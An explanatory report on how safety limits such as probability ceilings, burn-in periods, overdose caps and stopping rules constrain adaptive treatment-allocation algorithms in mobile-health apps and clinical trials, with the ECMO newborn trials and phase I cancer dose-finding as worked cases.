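# Safety constraints on adaptive algorithms in mobile health and clinical trials

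## How an algorithm learns which treatment works while treating people

An adaptive algorithm changes how it assigns treatments as results come in. Medical researchers use them in two main settings. In some clinical trials, an algorithm steers new patients towards the drug or dose that has done better so far. In mobile health, which delivers support through phones and wearable sensors, an algorithm decides when an app sends a prompt and which message a person gets. In both settings, the algorithm treats people before anyone knows which option works best, so its designers limit what it may do. A safety constraint is a limit that holds regardless of what the algorithm has learned.

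In all these cases, every assignment both treats a person and yields information about the treatment, and these two aims can conflict. A doctor who always gives the treatment that looks best today may never discover that another one is better. A trial that splits its patients evenly until the last one enrols yields information about both treatments, but it keeps assigning half of its patients to the worse one, even after the results lean heavily one way. Trying an option in order to learn about it is called exploration, and using the option that looks best on the evidence so far is called exploitation.

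Exploration often burdens some people and benefits others. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes individual ethics, which concerns the patients in a trial, from collective ethics, which concerns the wider population that benefits from a reliable answer. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) addresses the same trade-off in phone interventions, where statistically rich data help future users but may leave current participants worse off.

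### Thompson's proposal

In 1933 William R. Thompson published a paper in *Biometrika* on how to judge, from two small samples, whether one unknown probability exceeds another. He had medical treatments in mind. He suggested calculating the probability that one treatment is better than the other, given the results so far, and using that probability to guide the allocation of later patients. Villar (2023), in *Response-adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, stresses Thompson's ethical goal of having doctors act on data "however meagre" while they went on collecting more.

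This general approach is called response-adaptive randomization. It randomizes trial patients with probabilities that shift towards the treatment doing better so far. Each patient's chance of getting treatment *k* is a constant, such as one half, in an ordinary trial, but in a response-adaptive trial it depends on all earlier assignments and outcomes. Robertson and colleagues require every chance to stay above zero, which excludes rules that always give the next patient whichever treatment is currently doing best. Randomization keeps the treatment groups comparable, which those rules can't guarantee.

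Robertson and colleagues think that Thompson proposed the first adaptive trial design. Statisticians have written about the idea ever since, but trials that use it remain rare. Machine learning researchers adopted it much more eagerly, under the name Thompson sampling. The algorithm chooses each action with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one. Related algorithms now place advertisements and set prices online. Their use in mobile health is much more recent.

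### Actions, contexts and rewards

LowSalt4Life 2, a trial in Michigan, tests a phone app to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm that one group of participants received. Whenever the phone detects that a participant has arrived at a grocery store or restaurant, the algorithm chooses one of two actions, sending a reminder or sending nothing. The context is the information the phone has about the situation, including the time of day, the weather and whether the person has opened the app in the past week. The reward is the number the algorithm is designed to maximize. In this trial, it is 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise.

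A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of a few actions given the current context, receives a reward, and shifts towards actions that did well. The name refers to a gambler who has to find out which of several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, pays best by playing them. *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions* (Lei, 2017) was an early attempt to treat real-time health support as a contextual bandit problem. The versions built for advertisements and news articles had to be adapted because in health the resulting rule for choosing actions also has to be interpretable.

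*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines contextual bandits as decision problems with a horizon of one step, meaning that the action affects the immediate reward but not the next context. This simplification matters for safety. It fits a trial in which each patient arrives once and receives one treatment, but it is much less accurate for someone who receives prompts on their phone for six months. A prompt that works this afternoon may make the person a little more likely to ignore tomorrow's prompt or delete the app. A plain contextual bandit does not account for these later effects, so the designers have to account for them in some other way.

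The reward is also a simplification. The LowSalt4Life 2 team cared about salt intake, but no sensor could record whether a person had just chosen a low-salt meal, and asking each time would have been a burden, so the team used opening the app as the best available stand-in. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that this may fail when a participant has learned to choose well and no longer needs the app. The algorithm will then count the unopened app as a failed reminder and send fewer. The team accepted this because people tire of reminders anyway. With a different stand-in, the same kind of error could lead an algorithm to send more prompts instead of fewer.

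### A worked example

Suppose ten patients received treatment A and seven recovered, while ten others received treatment B and three recovered. Nothing was known beforehand about either success rate, so the calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of seven successes and three failures is proportional to *p*⁷(1 − *p*)³. Multiplying by a flat prior doesn't change that shape. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution has a density proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), so the updated belief about A, its posterior, is Beta(8, 4). The same steps give Beta(4, 8) for B. The posterior means are 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B, slightly closer to one half than the observed success rates of 0.7 and 0.3.

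Thompson sampling needs the probability that A's rate exceeds B's. When the parameters of the beta distributions are whole numbers, one can find this probability by counting. A's distribution, Beta(8, 4), is that of the eighth smallest of eleven numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, and B's, Beta(4, 8), is that of the fourth smallest of eleven. If eleven A numbers and eleven B numbers are ranked together, A's eighth smallest falls below B's fourth smallest only when at least eight of the eleven lowest places belong to A. There are 705,432 equally likely ways to distribute the labels, and this happens in 165² + 55² + 11² + 1² = 30,372 of them. (The first term counts 165 ways to put eight A's in the lower half times 165 ways to put the other three in the upper half.) The probability that A is better is therefore 1 − 30,372/705,432, or about 0.957.

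A computer can skip the sum by drawing one random value from each posterior and assigning the treatment with the higher draw, which selects A with exactly this probability.

Thompson sampling would thus give the next patient A with probability 0.957 and B with probability 0.043. A ceiling of 0.8 changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. Statisticians also use softer corrections. Robertson and colleagues describe one by Thall and Wathen, which raises both probabilities to a power *c* and rescales them to add up to one. Setting *c* = 0 gives equal randomization, and *c* = 1 gives Thompson sampling. Thall and Wathen suggest either setting *c* to one half or increasing it from near zero to one half as patients enroll.

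| Rule | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.957 | 0.043 |
| Thompson sampling with a ceiling of 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Thall and Wathen, *c* = 1/2 | 0.825 | 0.175 |
| Thall and Wathen, growing *c*, 21st patient of 200 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The ceiling and the fixed power of one half give similar assignment probabilities at this point, but they diverge later. When the probability that A is better reaches 0.999, the Thall and Wathen rule with *c* = 1/2 assigns A 97% of the time, while the ceiling still limits it to 80%. Only the ceiling is a safety constraint in the strict sense, because its limit does not depend on the data.

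The ceiling also means fewer recoveries when the algorithm favors the right treatment. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) defines regret as the gap between the reward from always choosing the best option and the reward the algorithm collects. Suppose the true success rates are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the assignment chances stay fixed for the next 100 patients. Equal randomization then loses 20 recoveries, the ceiling loses 8 and unrestricted Thompson sampling loses fewer than 2. If instead the first twenty patients' results were misleading and B is better by the same margin, Thompson sampling loses about 38 recoveries and the ceiling loses 32. The ceiling also assigns 20 patients to B, compared with about 4 under Thompson sampling, so the mistake is discovered sooner.

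Early results are often misleading when there are few patients. After one success on A and one failure on B, the same calculation gives a probability of 5/6, or 0.83, that A is better. An algorithm without a ceiling or an initial period of equal randomization would act on those two results.

Thall and colleagues reported in 2015 and 2016 that Thompson sampling could have up to a 43% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one, in a trial of at most 200 patients. Robertson and colleagues simulated success rates of 25% and 35% and found a chance of about 14%, compared with 7% for equal randomization and 1% or less for several other response-adaptive methods. Villar replicated the 43% figure but notes that the risk is greatest where the treatments barely differ, which is also where a wrong assignment harms a patient least. That is a reasonable defence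 of response-adaptive randomization in general, but a weaker defence of Thompson sampling without limits, which did worse than equal randomization on this measure in a trial of ordinary size.

Learning and treating do not always conflict, however. At the conference session where Villar spoke, Will Meurer of the University of Michigan compared adaptive and fixed versions of a three-treatment trial. When one treatment had a success rate of 65% and the other two 50%, the adaptive version gave the best treatment to 48% of patients instead of 33%, and its power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was 90% instead of 88%. When two of the three treatments were equally good, the adaptive version gave a good one to 84% of patients instead of 67%, but its power was 76% instead of 86%. Whether patients in the trial gain at the expense of later ones depends on how the treatments compare, which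 nobody knows when the trial begins.

Meurer also presented a survey in which emergency-department patients watched a video about an imaginary stroke trial. Of those who saw an adaptive version, 67% agreed to take part, compared with 54% of those who saw a standard version. But 62% of the adaptive group correctly identified how the trial would allocate treatment, compared with 85% of the standard group, so misunderstanding may explain some of the added willingness.

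### Part of the experiment or part of the treatment

Response-adaptive drug trials and phone interventions that learn use the same mathematics for different purposes. In a drug trial, the algorithm is part of the experiment. It influences who gets which drug, but doctors who prescribe the drug after the trial don't use the algorithm. In a phone intervention, the algorithm is part of the treatment, so anyone who later uses the app also gets the algorithm, which may still be learning. Limits on the app's algorithm therefore have to last as long as people use the app, whereas those on a trial's algorithm are needed only until the trial ends.

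Most of the phone interventions in this report are just-in-time adaptive interventions. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* defines these as designs that aim to give the right type and amount of support at the right time, by adapting to a person's changing state and surroundings. The system, usually on a phone, uses current data to decide whether to offer support and what kind. It doesn't have to learn anything, since it can follow a fixed rule that a designer wrote in advance, such as "send a breathing exercise when the sensor indicates stress".

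To find out whether such a rule would help, researchers commonly run a micro-randomized trial, which randomizes each participant again at every decision time, often hundreds of times. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes the method as a way to learn whether, and under what circumstances, the components of a just-in-time intervention are effective. For example, in the trial protocol *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence*, the system picks one of three reminders at random at every scheduled mealtime, and the researchers check whether the participant logs a meal in the next two hours. Because the same person gets different reminders on different occasions, the researchers can see which one works and whether its effect wears off. A micro-randomized trial that keeps its probabilities fixed throughout explores without exploiting.

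For the first two months of LowSalt4Life 2, participants in the group with reminders get one at 80% of their arrivals, chosen at random. Half of that group then moves to the contextual bandit, which sets the probability of a reminder according to context, while the other half continues as before. The trial can therefore test the learning algorithm much as it would test a drug, by comparing people who have it with people who do not. Thompson sampling suits this purpose because it keeps some randomness in each decision. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that, with minor modifications, this lets researchers work out afterwards whether and when the reminders helped.

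### Where a safety constraint can act

Gazi and colleagues observe that an algorithm that learns from people cannot explore freely, because it may harm them, burden them or drive them away. Designers can intervene at six points:

- They can restrict the set of permitted actions, so that a dose above a certain level or a message that no clinician has approved is never among the options.
- They can restrict the moment of action with an availability rule, which forbids an intervention at certain times, for example while the person may be driving.
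- They can keep the assignment probabilities between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling, a technique known as probability clipping, which the walking app HeartSteps used.
- They can build the cost of an intervention into the reward, so that a prompt has to achieve more than a brief response to count as a success.
- They can control the updating, as LowSalt4Life 2 did by letting the algorithm revise its rules only two and four months after each person joined, and they can specify a fallback method, a backup procedure that runs when the algorithm or its data fail.
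- They can give named people the power to pause the algorithm, override it or end the study.

The last of these usually involves people outside the research team. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must approve research on people before it starts. It commonly looks for equipoise, which is real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. A data monitoring board of independent experts sees a trial's results while it runs and can recommend changing or stopping it.

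## The ECMO trials in newborns: adaptation with too few limits

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, keeps a patient alive by oxygenating the blood outside the body. Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, describe the traditional version. Blood drains from the heart through a tube in a neck vein, and a pump sends it through an artificial lung and a warmer, then back into the body through the carotid artery. This lets the patient's lungs rest for a few days while they heal. The treatment has serious risks. Patients must be given a drug to stop their blood from clotting, and the drug can lead to bleeding in the brain. In the 1980s, doctors also usually tied off the carotid artery permanently.

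Robert Bartlett, an American surgeon, reported the first successful use of ECMO in a newborn in 1975. The candidates were babies whose lungs were failing despite the best ventilator and drug treatment. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, explains that they seemed ideal for ECMO because many were full-term and otherwise healthy, so those who survived the first days had good prospects. Some hospitals reported that over 80% of their ECMO infants survived, and believed that at most 20% of them would have lived without it. None of these reports included infants who had received conventional care over the same period.

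### The Michigan trial, infant by infant

Bartlett's group at the University of Michigan felt compelled to run a randomized trial, but Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) explain in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* that they were reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from every second infant. They therefore chose the randomized play-the-winner rule, which no clinical study had used before.

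The rule works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. To assign an infant, one draws a ball at random, notes the treatment and puts the ball back. If an infant survives on ECMO or dies on conventional care, an ECMO ball goes in. If an infant dies on ECMO or survives on conventional care, a conventional-care ball goes in. The next infant's chance of ECMO is the share of ECMO balls in the urn.

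| Infant | ECMO balls : conventional balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | ECMO | survived |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 0.67 | conventional | died |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 0.75 | ECMO | survived |
| 4 | 4 : 1 | 0.80 | ECMO | survived |
| 5 | 5 : 1 | 0.83 | ECMO | survived |
| 6 | 6 : 1 | 0.86 | ECMO | survived |
| 7 | 7 : 1 | 0.88 | ECMO | survived |
| 8 | 8 : 1 | 0.89 | ECMO | survived |
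| 9 | 9 : 1 | 0.90 | ECMO | survived |
| 10 | 10 : 1 | 0.91 | ECMO | survived |
| 11 and 12 | no draw | 1 | ECMO | survived |

The team had planned to stop randomizing once they had added ten balls of one kind, and then to use only the treatment with the better results. They chose ten because it gave them at least a 95% chance of picking the better treatment, provided that at least 80% of infants survived on it and that its survival rate was at least 40 percentage points higher than the other's. Their abstract describes all 11 ECMO infants as randomly chosen, but the draw assigned only nine of them to ECMO.

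The trial therefore had only one baby to compare with those given ECMO. That baby entered the trial at five days old and died at 13 days. It had the most acidic blood and the highest carbon dioxide level of the 12 infants, and commentators at the time called it the sickest in the study. If it had survived, the urn would have held two balls for each treatment instead of three for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, and the third infant would have had an even chance of either.

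With so little evidence on conventional care, the conclusion depended on the claim that 80% to 100% of such infants would have died without ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledged this and cited a death rate above 90% in their own unit before 1981. They also reported that, of ten further infants who met the entry criteria after the trial, all eight who received ECMO survived and the two who did not died. Ware objects that they gave no data on the infants treated before 1981. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar condition survived on a modified form of ventilation. NICHD, the US government institute for child health, sponsored a workshop on ECMO, and in its *Report of the Workshop on Diffusion of ECMO Technology* (1993) the sociologist Ann Greer notes that some writers suspected the older ventilator treatment had itself caused many of the deaths. If so,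 gentler ventilation might have been the remedy.

Statisticians also disputed the evidence. Ware and a colleague pointed out that a rule that always names a winner would pick the new treatment half the time even if the two treatments were equally good. A later exact calculation by L. J. Wei, one of the rule's inventors, put the one-sided P value at 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The statistician Donald Berry disagreed with the critics in a comment printed with Ware's paper. He argued that the 50% error rate averages over results that might have occurred but didn't, and that the trial and the earlier records together gave ample evidence for ECMO.

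The urn also adapted to a narrow definition of success. An infant counted as a success once its lungs had recovered, whatever happened afterwards. Three of the 11 survivors later died, one at 18 months after a brain bleed during ECMO and severe neurological damage. The other two had conditions that doctors had not diagnosed before ECMO began. The only control infant died, so the trial could not compare disability between the two treatments.

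### The Harvard trial and its limit of four deaths

Ware and medical colleagues at two Harvard hospitals in Boston did not think the Michigan result justified routine use of ECMO, but they too worried about randomizing infants to a treatment that might be far worse. They found 13 infants with severe disease in their own records for 1982 and 1983, 11 of whom had died.

Their design had two stages. In the first, they randomized infants in blocks of four, two to each treatment, until either group reached four deaths. In the second, every infant would get the other treatment until that group also reached four deaths or had enough survivors to establish a difference. The limit on deaths reduced the chance of detecting a difference. Ware calculated that if true survival was 20% on conventional care and 80% on ECMO, that chance was 55% with a limit of three deaths, 77% with a limit of four and 84%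 with a limit of five.

The trial began in February 1986. Of the first 19 infants, ten received conventional care and four of them died, while all nine on ECMO survived. The team then gave ECMO to 20 more infants, and 19 survived. The clinical report, *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates* (1989), reports the same counts.

Under conventional care, 40% of the infants died, far fewer than the 85% the old records had suggested. The difference could be due to chance in groups this small. But Ware concedes that the team had searched the records for subgroups with high mortality, which would exaggerate the risk of death. That weakens Berry's case for relying on past patients, and it shows how much the Michigan trial lost by having only one control.

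The randomized stage alone gave a P value of 0.054. Ware also calculated an 89% probability that ECMO was better, 10% that the treatments were equal and 1% that ECMO was worse, using a deliberately cautious starting assumption, and concluded that further randomization would have been hard to defend. The 20 infants in the second stage add less evidence than one might expect because no infants received conventional care at the same time. Any change in the patients or their care during that stage would have looked like an effect of ECMO.

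An ordinary trial would have needed only ten infants in each group to detect the same difference, so the Harvard team came within one infant of completing one. They had rejected that design because eight or more of the ten infants on conventional care might have died, whereas their limit capped deaths in that group at four.

Critics objected to the trial for opposite reasons. Truog, a Harvard bioethicist and intensive-care doctor, quotes two of them in his lecture *Ethical Conflicts in Randomized Controlled Trials*. Berry thought the knowledge gained was not worth the extra deaths, while the statistician Colin Begg thought the team stopped conventional treatment too soon.

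### Asking only some of the parents

In both American trials, investigators randomized infants before seeking consent, then sought it only from the parents of those assigned to ECMO. The other parents did not learn that their infants had been randomized. The statistician Marvin Zelen had proposed this approach in 1979.

Bartlett and colleagues argued that consent was necessary only for the new treatment. They feared that asking everyone would present distraught families with options they could not fully understand, and leave them feeling guilty if the baby died. According to Truog, the Harvard investigators reasoned that infants on conventional care were not really research subjects and that their parents had no real choice, since the trial would not have let them choose ECMO. They also expected unbearable pressure to switch infants from conventional care if parents knew about ECMO. The team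 argued over the question for weeks, and two ethics committees approved the plan.

The federal office responsible for protecting research subjects reprimanded the hospital. Truog quotes the office's director, Charles McCarthy, and the health lawyer George Annas, who objected that the hospital's ethics committee had made decisions that belonged to the parents, and that the doctors had behaved as physicians did before informed consent existed.

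The objections are stronger than the defence. The investigators randomized the infants on conventional care and counted their deaths as results, so those infants were research subjects in any ordinary sense. Sparing parents distress is a more serious reason, but the fear of pressure to switch was more about the trial's survival than the families' welfare. Truog concludes that the method eases the burden on investigators and is probably unacceptable. The method can also distort the evidence. Elbourne and colleagues point out that a doctor who already knows the assignment may decide not to approach certain parents, and that only one group can refuse.

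### The UK trial

By 1990 more than 60 American centres offered ECMO to newborns, and over 3,000 infants had received it. Doctors outside the United States were slower to adopt it. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, attribute this to the poor quality of the two American trials and particular concern about the lack of evidence on cost-effectiveness.

*UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) reports a trial that enrolled 185 infants from 55 hospitals between 1993 and 1995. Conventional, non-adaptive randomisation assigned 93 of them to transfer to an ECMO centre and 92 to continued care where they were. Thirty infants died in the ECMO group and 54 in the other, a relative risk of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.77). Elsewhere in the abstract, the deaths add up to 83 instead of 84,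 but this doesn't affect the conclusion. The organizers stopped recruitment early on the advice of an independent data monitoring board.

| Trial and stage | Deaths, ECMO group | Deaths, conventional group |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, randomized | 0 of 9 | 1 of 1 |
| Michigan, after randomization | 0 of 2 | none treated |
| Harvard, randomized | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Harvard, after randomization | 1 of 20 | none treated |
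| UK, randomized | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

ECMO saved lives in the UK trial, but about a third of the infants assigned to it died, compared with one of the 40 who received it in the two American trials. The trials are not directly comparable, because the UK trial included 35 infants with a hole in the diaphragm, a condition with a very poor outlook that the Harvard team excluded, and 16% of the UK trial's ECMO group never received ECMO. Still, nobody could have predicted the UK death rates from the American results.

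The UK trial also found that ECMO had not simply replaced deaths with severe disability. In *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2001) followed the survivors to age four and reported a favourable outcome. Elbourne and colleagues, who took part in the trial, report that 30 of the 60 ECMO children examined had a disability, three of them severe, compared with 22 of 35 in the other group, none severe.

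If the infants on conventional care had died at the same rate as those in the ECMO group, about 24 fewer would have died. Truog, using a slightly different survival count, asks whether 22 babies were unnecessarily "sacrificed". The same calculation gives about four excess deaths in the Harvard trial and one in the Michigan trial.

Of the three designs, Michigan's was the best for the infants enrolled. But the trial failed to convince many of the doctors it was meant to convince, and over 100 infants received conventional care in later trials. A larger control group in Michigan might have spared some of them. The UK trial would probably still have been necessary, because no study of a dozen infants could have answered the questions about cost and disability.

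### Guaranteeing a minimum in each group

The imbalance in Michigan was a likely result of the rule. Suppose, as the team roughly expected, that every infant on ECMO survives and every infant on conventional care dies. Each result then adds an ECMO ball, whichever treatment the infant received, so the tenth infant has a 10 in 11 chance of ECMO. The chance that at most one of the ten gets conventional care is 36%. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Another remedy is to randomize equally at first, often called a burn-in, which guarantees a minimum number of patients in each group before adaptation begins.

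| Rule for ten infants | Average number on conventional care | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|
| Urn starting with one pair of balls | 2.0 | 36% |
| Urn starting with two pairs | 2.7 | 19% |
| Urn starting with three pairs | 3.1 | 13% |
| Two balanced blocks of four, then the one-pair urn | 4.2 | 0% |
| Fair coin throughout | 5.0 | 1% |

Under the same assumption, the middle column is also the average number of deaths, so the balanced blocks would lead to about two more deaths than the urn that the team used. The guarantee would add that many deaths if conventional care is as bad as the team feared, and fewer at the death rates in the Harvard and UK trials.

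Probability clipping would not have been enough in so small a trial. After the first two infants, the Michigan urn had a 27% chance of assigning the next eight to ECMO if all of them survived. A ceiling of 0.8 on the chance of ECMO would have reduced this only to 16%. Over hundreds of assignments, a ceiling reliably leaves some patients in each group, but with ten infants the designers have to fix the number in each group directly.

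Robertson and colleagues attribute the scarcity of response-adaptive trials over the next 20 years largely to the ECMO controversy. One exception was a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, which used the same play-the-winner rule but added a burn-in to prevent large imbalances.

Where the outcome is death, a burn-in has another advantage over keeping a small fixed chance of the losing treatment until the end, because most assignments to the worse treatment come early, while doctors still have reason to doubt which one it is. Ware disliked long periods of very unequal odds because they occasionally assign a patient to a treatment that already looks inferior. In the Michigan trial, the tenth infant still had a 1 in 11 chance of conventional care, although seven infants in a row had survived on ECMO since the only control died.

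## Dose-finding trials: a ceiling on the risk of overdose

The first trial of a cancer drug in people can't begin with a burn-in, because some doses may be dangerously toxic and nobody knows which. Researchers start with a low dose and decide after each patient or small group whether to raise, keep or lower it. This procedure is an adaptive algorithm, although the most common version is simple enough to apply without a computer.

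Patients in these phase I trials usually have advanced cancer that existing treatments no longer control. Doses that are too low also harm them by wasting what may be their last chance to benefit. That chance is small. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* cites a review of 460 trials from 1991 to 2002, in which 10.6% of the patients assessed responded to treatment.

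Before the trial, the investigators list the side effects they consider too severe to accept, called dose-limiting toxicities. They then look for the maximum tolerated dose, the dose expected to cause such a toxicity in a chosen proportion of patients. This proportion is often between 20% and 35% (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019, *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*). Even if the investigators find the right dose, it is therefore expected to cause severe side effects in about a fifth to a third of the patients who receive it.

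### The 3+3 rule

Most phase I cancer trials use the 3+3 rule. Three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three receive the next dose up. If one of the three does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity. If two or more patients at a dose have one, the trial ends, and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

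The rule is cautious and easy to follow, but each decision is based on very little data. A dose with a true toxicity rate of 50% passes 17% of the time, while one with a rate of 20% fails 29% of the time. Wheeler and colleagues also object that the rule doesn't use results from any other dose and has no target rate, so the dose it selects may be much more or less toxic than the doctors intended.

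### Continual reassessment, step by step

The continual reassessment method, first published in 1990, uses the results at each dose to estimate the risk at all the others. Lévy and colleagues used it to test ssHHT, a drug injected under the skin, in patients with advanced acute myeloid leukaemia. Their report, *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine*, describes the procedure:

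1. The investigators chose five doses (0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 6 mg per square metre of body surface per day) and a target rate of 33%.
2. They guessed the toxicity rate at each dose, drawing on experience and the literature. Their guesses were 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50%.
3. They fitted a curve to the guesses, with one adjustable number that raises or lowers the risk at every dose together. A prior distribution expressed their uncertainty about that number.
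4. After each group of three patients, they used Bayes' theorem to update the number, and with it all five estimated rates.
5. The next three patients were due to receive the dose with an estimated rate closest to 33%. Steps 4 and 5 then repeated until the trial reached its planned size or met a stopping rule.

The curve in this trial was *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(3 + *βd*)), where *p* is the toxicity rate, *β* is the adjustable number and *d* is a label for the dose. The labels run from −5.94 for the lowest dose to −3 for the highest, so that the curve matches the initial guesses when *β* is 1. Because the labels are negative, a larger *β* means a lower risk at every dose.

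None of the first three patients, who received the lowest dose, 0.5 mg, had a dose-limiting toxicity. With the trial's prior, this result raises the average value of *β* from 1 to about 1.7. At that value, the estimated toxicity rate at 6 mg falls from 50% to about 11%. The estimated rates at all five doses are then below the target, and the rate at the highest dose, 6 mg, is the closest to it. The method therefore proposed a twelvefold increase based on three patients.

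The investigators refused and gave 3 mg instead. One of the next three patients had a toxicity, which raises the estimate for 6 mg to about 55% and puts the estimate for 5 mg closest to the target. The remaining 12 patients received 5 mg, and the trial selected it as the maximum tolerated dose.

| Dose (mg/m² per day) | Initial guess | Patients | Dose-limiting toxicities | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
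| 0.5 | 5% | 3 | 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | – | 12% |
| 3 | 15% | 3 | 1 | 17% |
| 5 | 33% | 12 | 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 50% | 0 | – | 53% |

The final estimates implied an average of between one and two toxicities for every three patients on 6 mg, compared with one for every six on 3 mg. Curves with one parameter are prone to such jumps because every result changes all the estimates at once. Curves with two parameters follow the true shape better, but they usually take longer to reach the right dose.

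### Capping the probability of an overdose

Choosing the dose closest to the target treats overshooting and undershooting as equally bad. Escalation with overdose control adds a cap on the risk of overdose. The next patient may receive a dose only if the probability that it exceeds the maximum tolerated dose, given the data so far, is at most a fixed value called the feasibility bound. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib that used a cap of 25%.

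The leukaemia trial had no such cap, but we can use its model to estimate the effect of adding one. After the first three patients, the probability of exceeding the target was about 12% for 3 mg, just over 25% for 5 mg and 40% for 6 mg. A 25% cap would have made 3 mg the highest permitted dose, which is the dose the investigators chose by judgment. Applied from the start, however, the same cap would have excluded even the lowest dose, 0.5 mg, because the vague prior gave it a 46% probability of being too toxic, so a trial with overdose control needs a prior designed for it.

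*GUIP1*, which presents software for these designs, states that the expected proportion of patients who receive a dose above the maximum tolerated one stays within the bound. This guarantee is an average, and it depends on the model and prior being reasonable. If they are badly wrong, the same error affects one group of patients after another, so the overdoses will be concentrated in a few trials. The cap also does not limit each patient's risk of toxicity to 25%. A patient who receives exactly the maximum tolerated dose in a trial with a 33% target still has a one in three chance of a severe side effect.

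Some trials raise the cap as they collect more data. Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, found that raising it on a fixed schedule can give the next patient a higher dose right after someone has had a toxicity, which never happens with a constant cap. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, proposed making the cap depend on the toxicities observed so far.

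### When to drop a dose altogether

A stopping rule excludes a dose for the rest of the trial. Suppose a trial drops a dose once there is more than a 0.95 probability that its toxicity rate exceeds 0.30. The calculation starts from a uniform prior, as in the earlier example of treatments A and B, and uses only the results at that dose.

If two of the first three patients have a toxicity, the posterior is Beta(3, 2). The probability that the true toxicity rate is below the limit of 0.30 is 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴, or 0.084, so the probability that it exceeds the limit is about 0.92 and the trial keeps the dose. If all three have a toxicity, the posterior is Beta(4, 1). The probability that the rate is below the limit is then 0.3⁴, or 0.008, so the probability that it exceeds the limit is about 0.99 and the trial drops the dose.

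A dose that has just harmed two patients out of three can remain in the trial without being given to the next patient, because the method for choosing doses will usually have moved to a lower one already. The stopping rule determines only whether the trial can return to that dose later.

The table shows the effect of other thresholds when the trial checks after three patients and again after six. The last two columns give the chance of dropping the dose by the sixth patient.

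| Rule | Toxicities needed to drop the dose | True rate 20% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.80 | 2 of 3, or 3 of 6 | 15% | 70% |
| Threshold 0.90 | 2 of 3, or 4 of 6 | 11% | 55% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 3 of 3, or 4 of 6 | 2% | 36% |
| Threshold 0.99 | 3 of 3, or 5 of 6 | 1% | 17% |
| 3+3 rule | 2 of 3, or 2 of 6 | 29% | 83% |

A threshold of 0.95 is lenient because it requires strong evidence of harm before a dose is dropped. A dose that injures half of its patients has a 64% chance of remaining in the trial after six patients have received it. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 nearly doubles the chance of catching such a dose, but it also causes more acceptable doses to be dropped by chance.

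Real trials have used lower thresholds than 0.95. *A phase I study of docetaxel plus synthetic lycopene* describes a prostate cancer trial that would have stopped if the probability of a toxicity rate above 20% at the lowest dose had passed 0.85. The Viola trial in leukaemia used 0.72, but for the probability that the risk at the lowest dose was at least 10% above the target. Its statisticians adjusted the threshold until the trial would stop at the number of toxicities that worried the clinicians. Starting from that number seems sensible, since doctors can judge "two out of three" more easily than a posterior probability.

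### Limits that do not depend on the model

The feasibility bound is fixed, but whether a dose satisfies it depends on the model. Investigators therefore add rules that apply regardless of what the model has learned.

Many trials forbid skipping an untried dose. In the leukaemia trial, this rule would have allowed only 1 mg after the first three patients, which is more cautious than the investigators were. Trials also commonly start below the dose the investigators expect to be right. Viola's team had seven possible doses and initially guessed that the fourth was right, but started at the third. Another rule forbids raising the dose for the next patient after a toxicity.

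Waiting periods limit how many people can receive a dose before its effects appear. Regulators may require investigators to observe the first patient in a group before treating the others. Wheeler and colleagues link the need for this monitoring to the disastrous phase I trials of TeGenero's antibody TGN1412 and Bial's drug BIA 10-2474.

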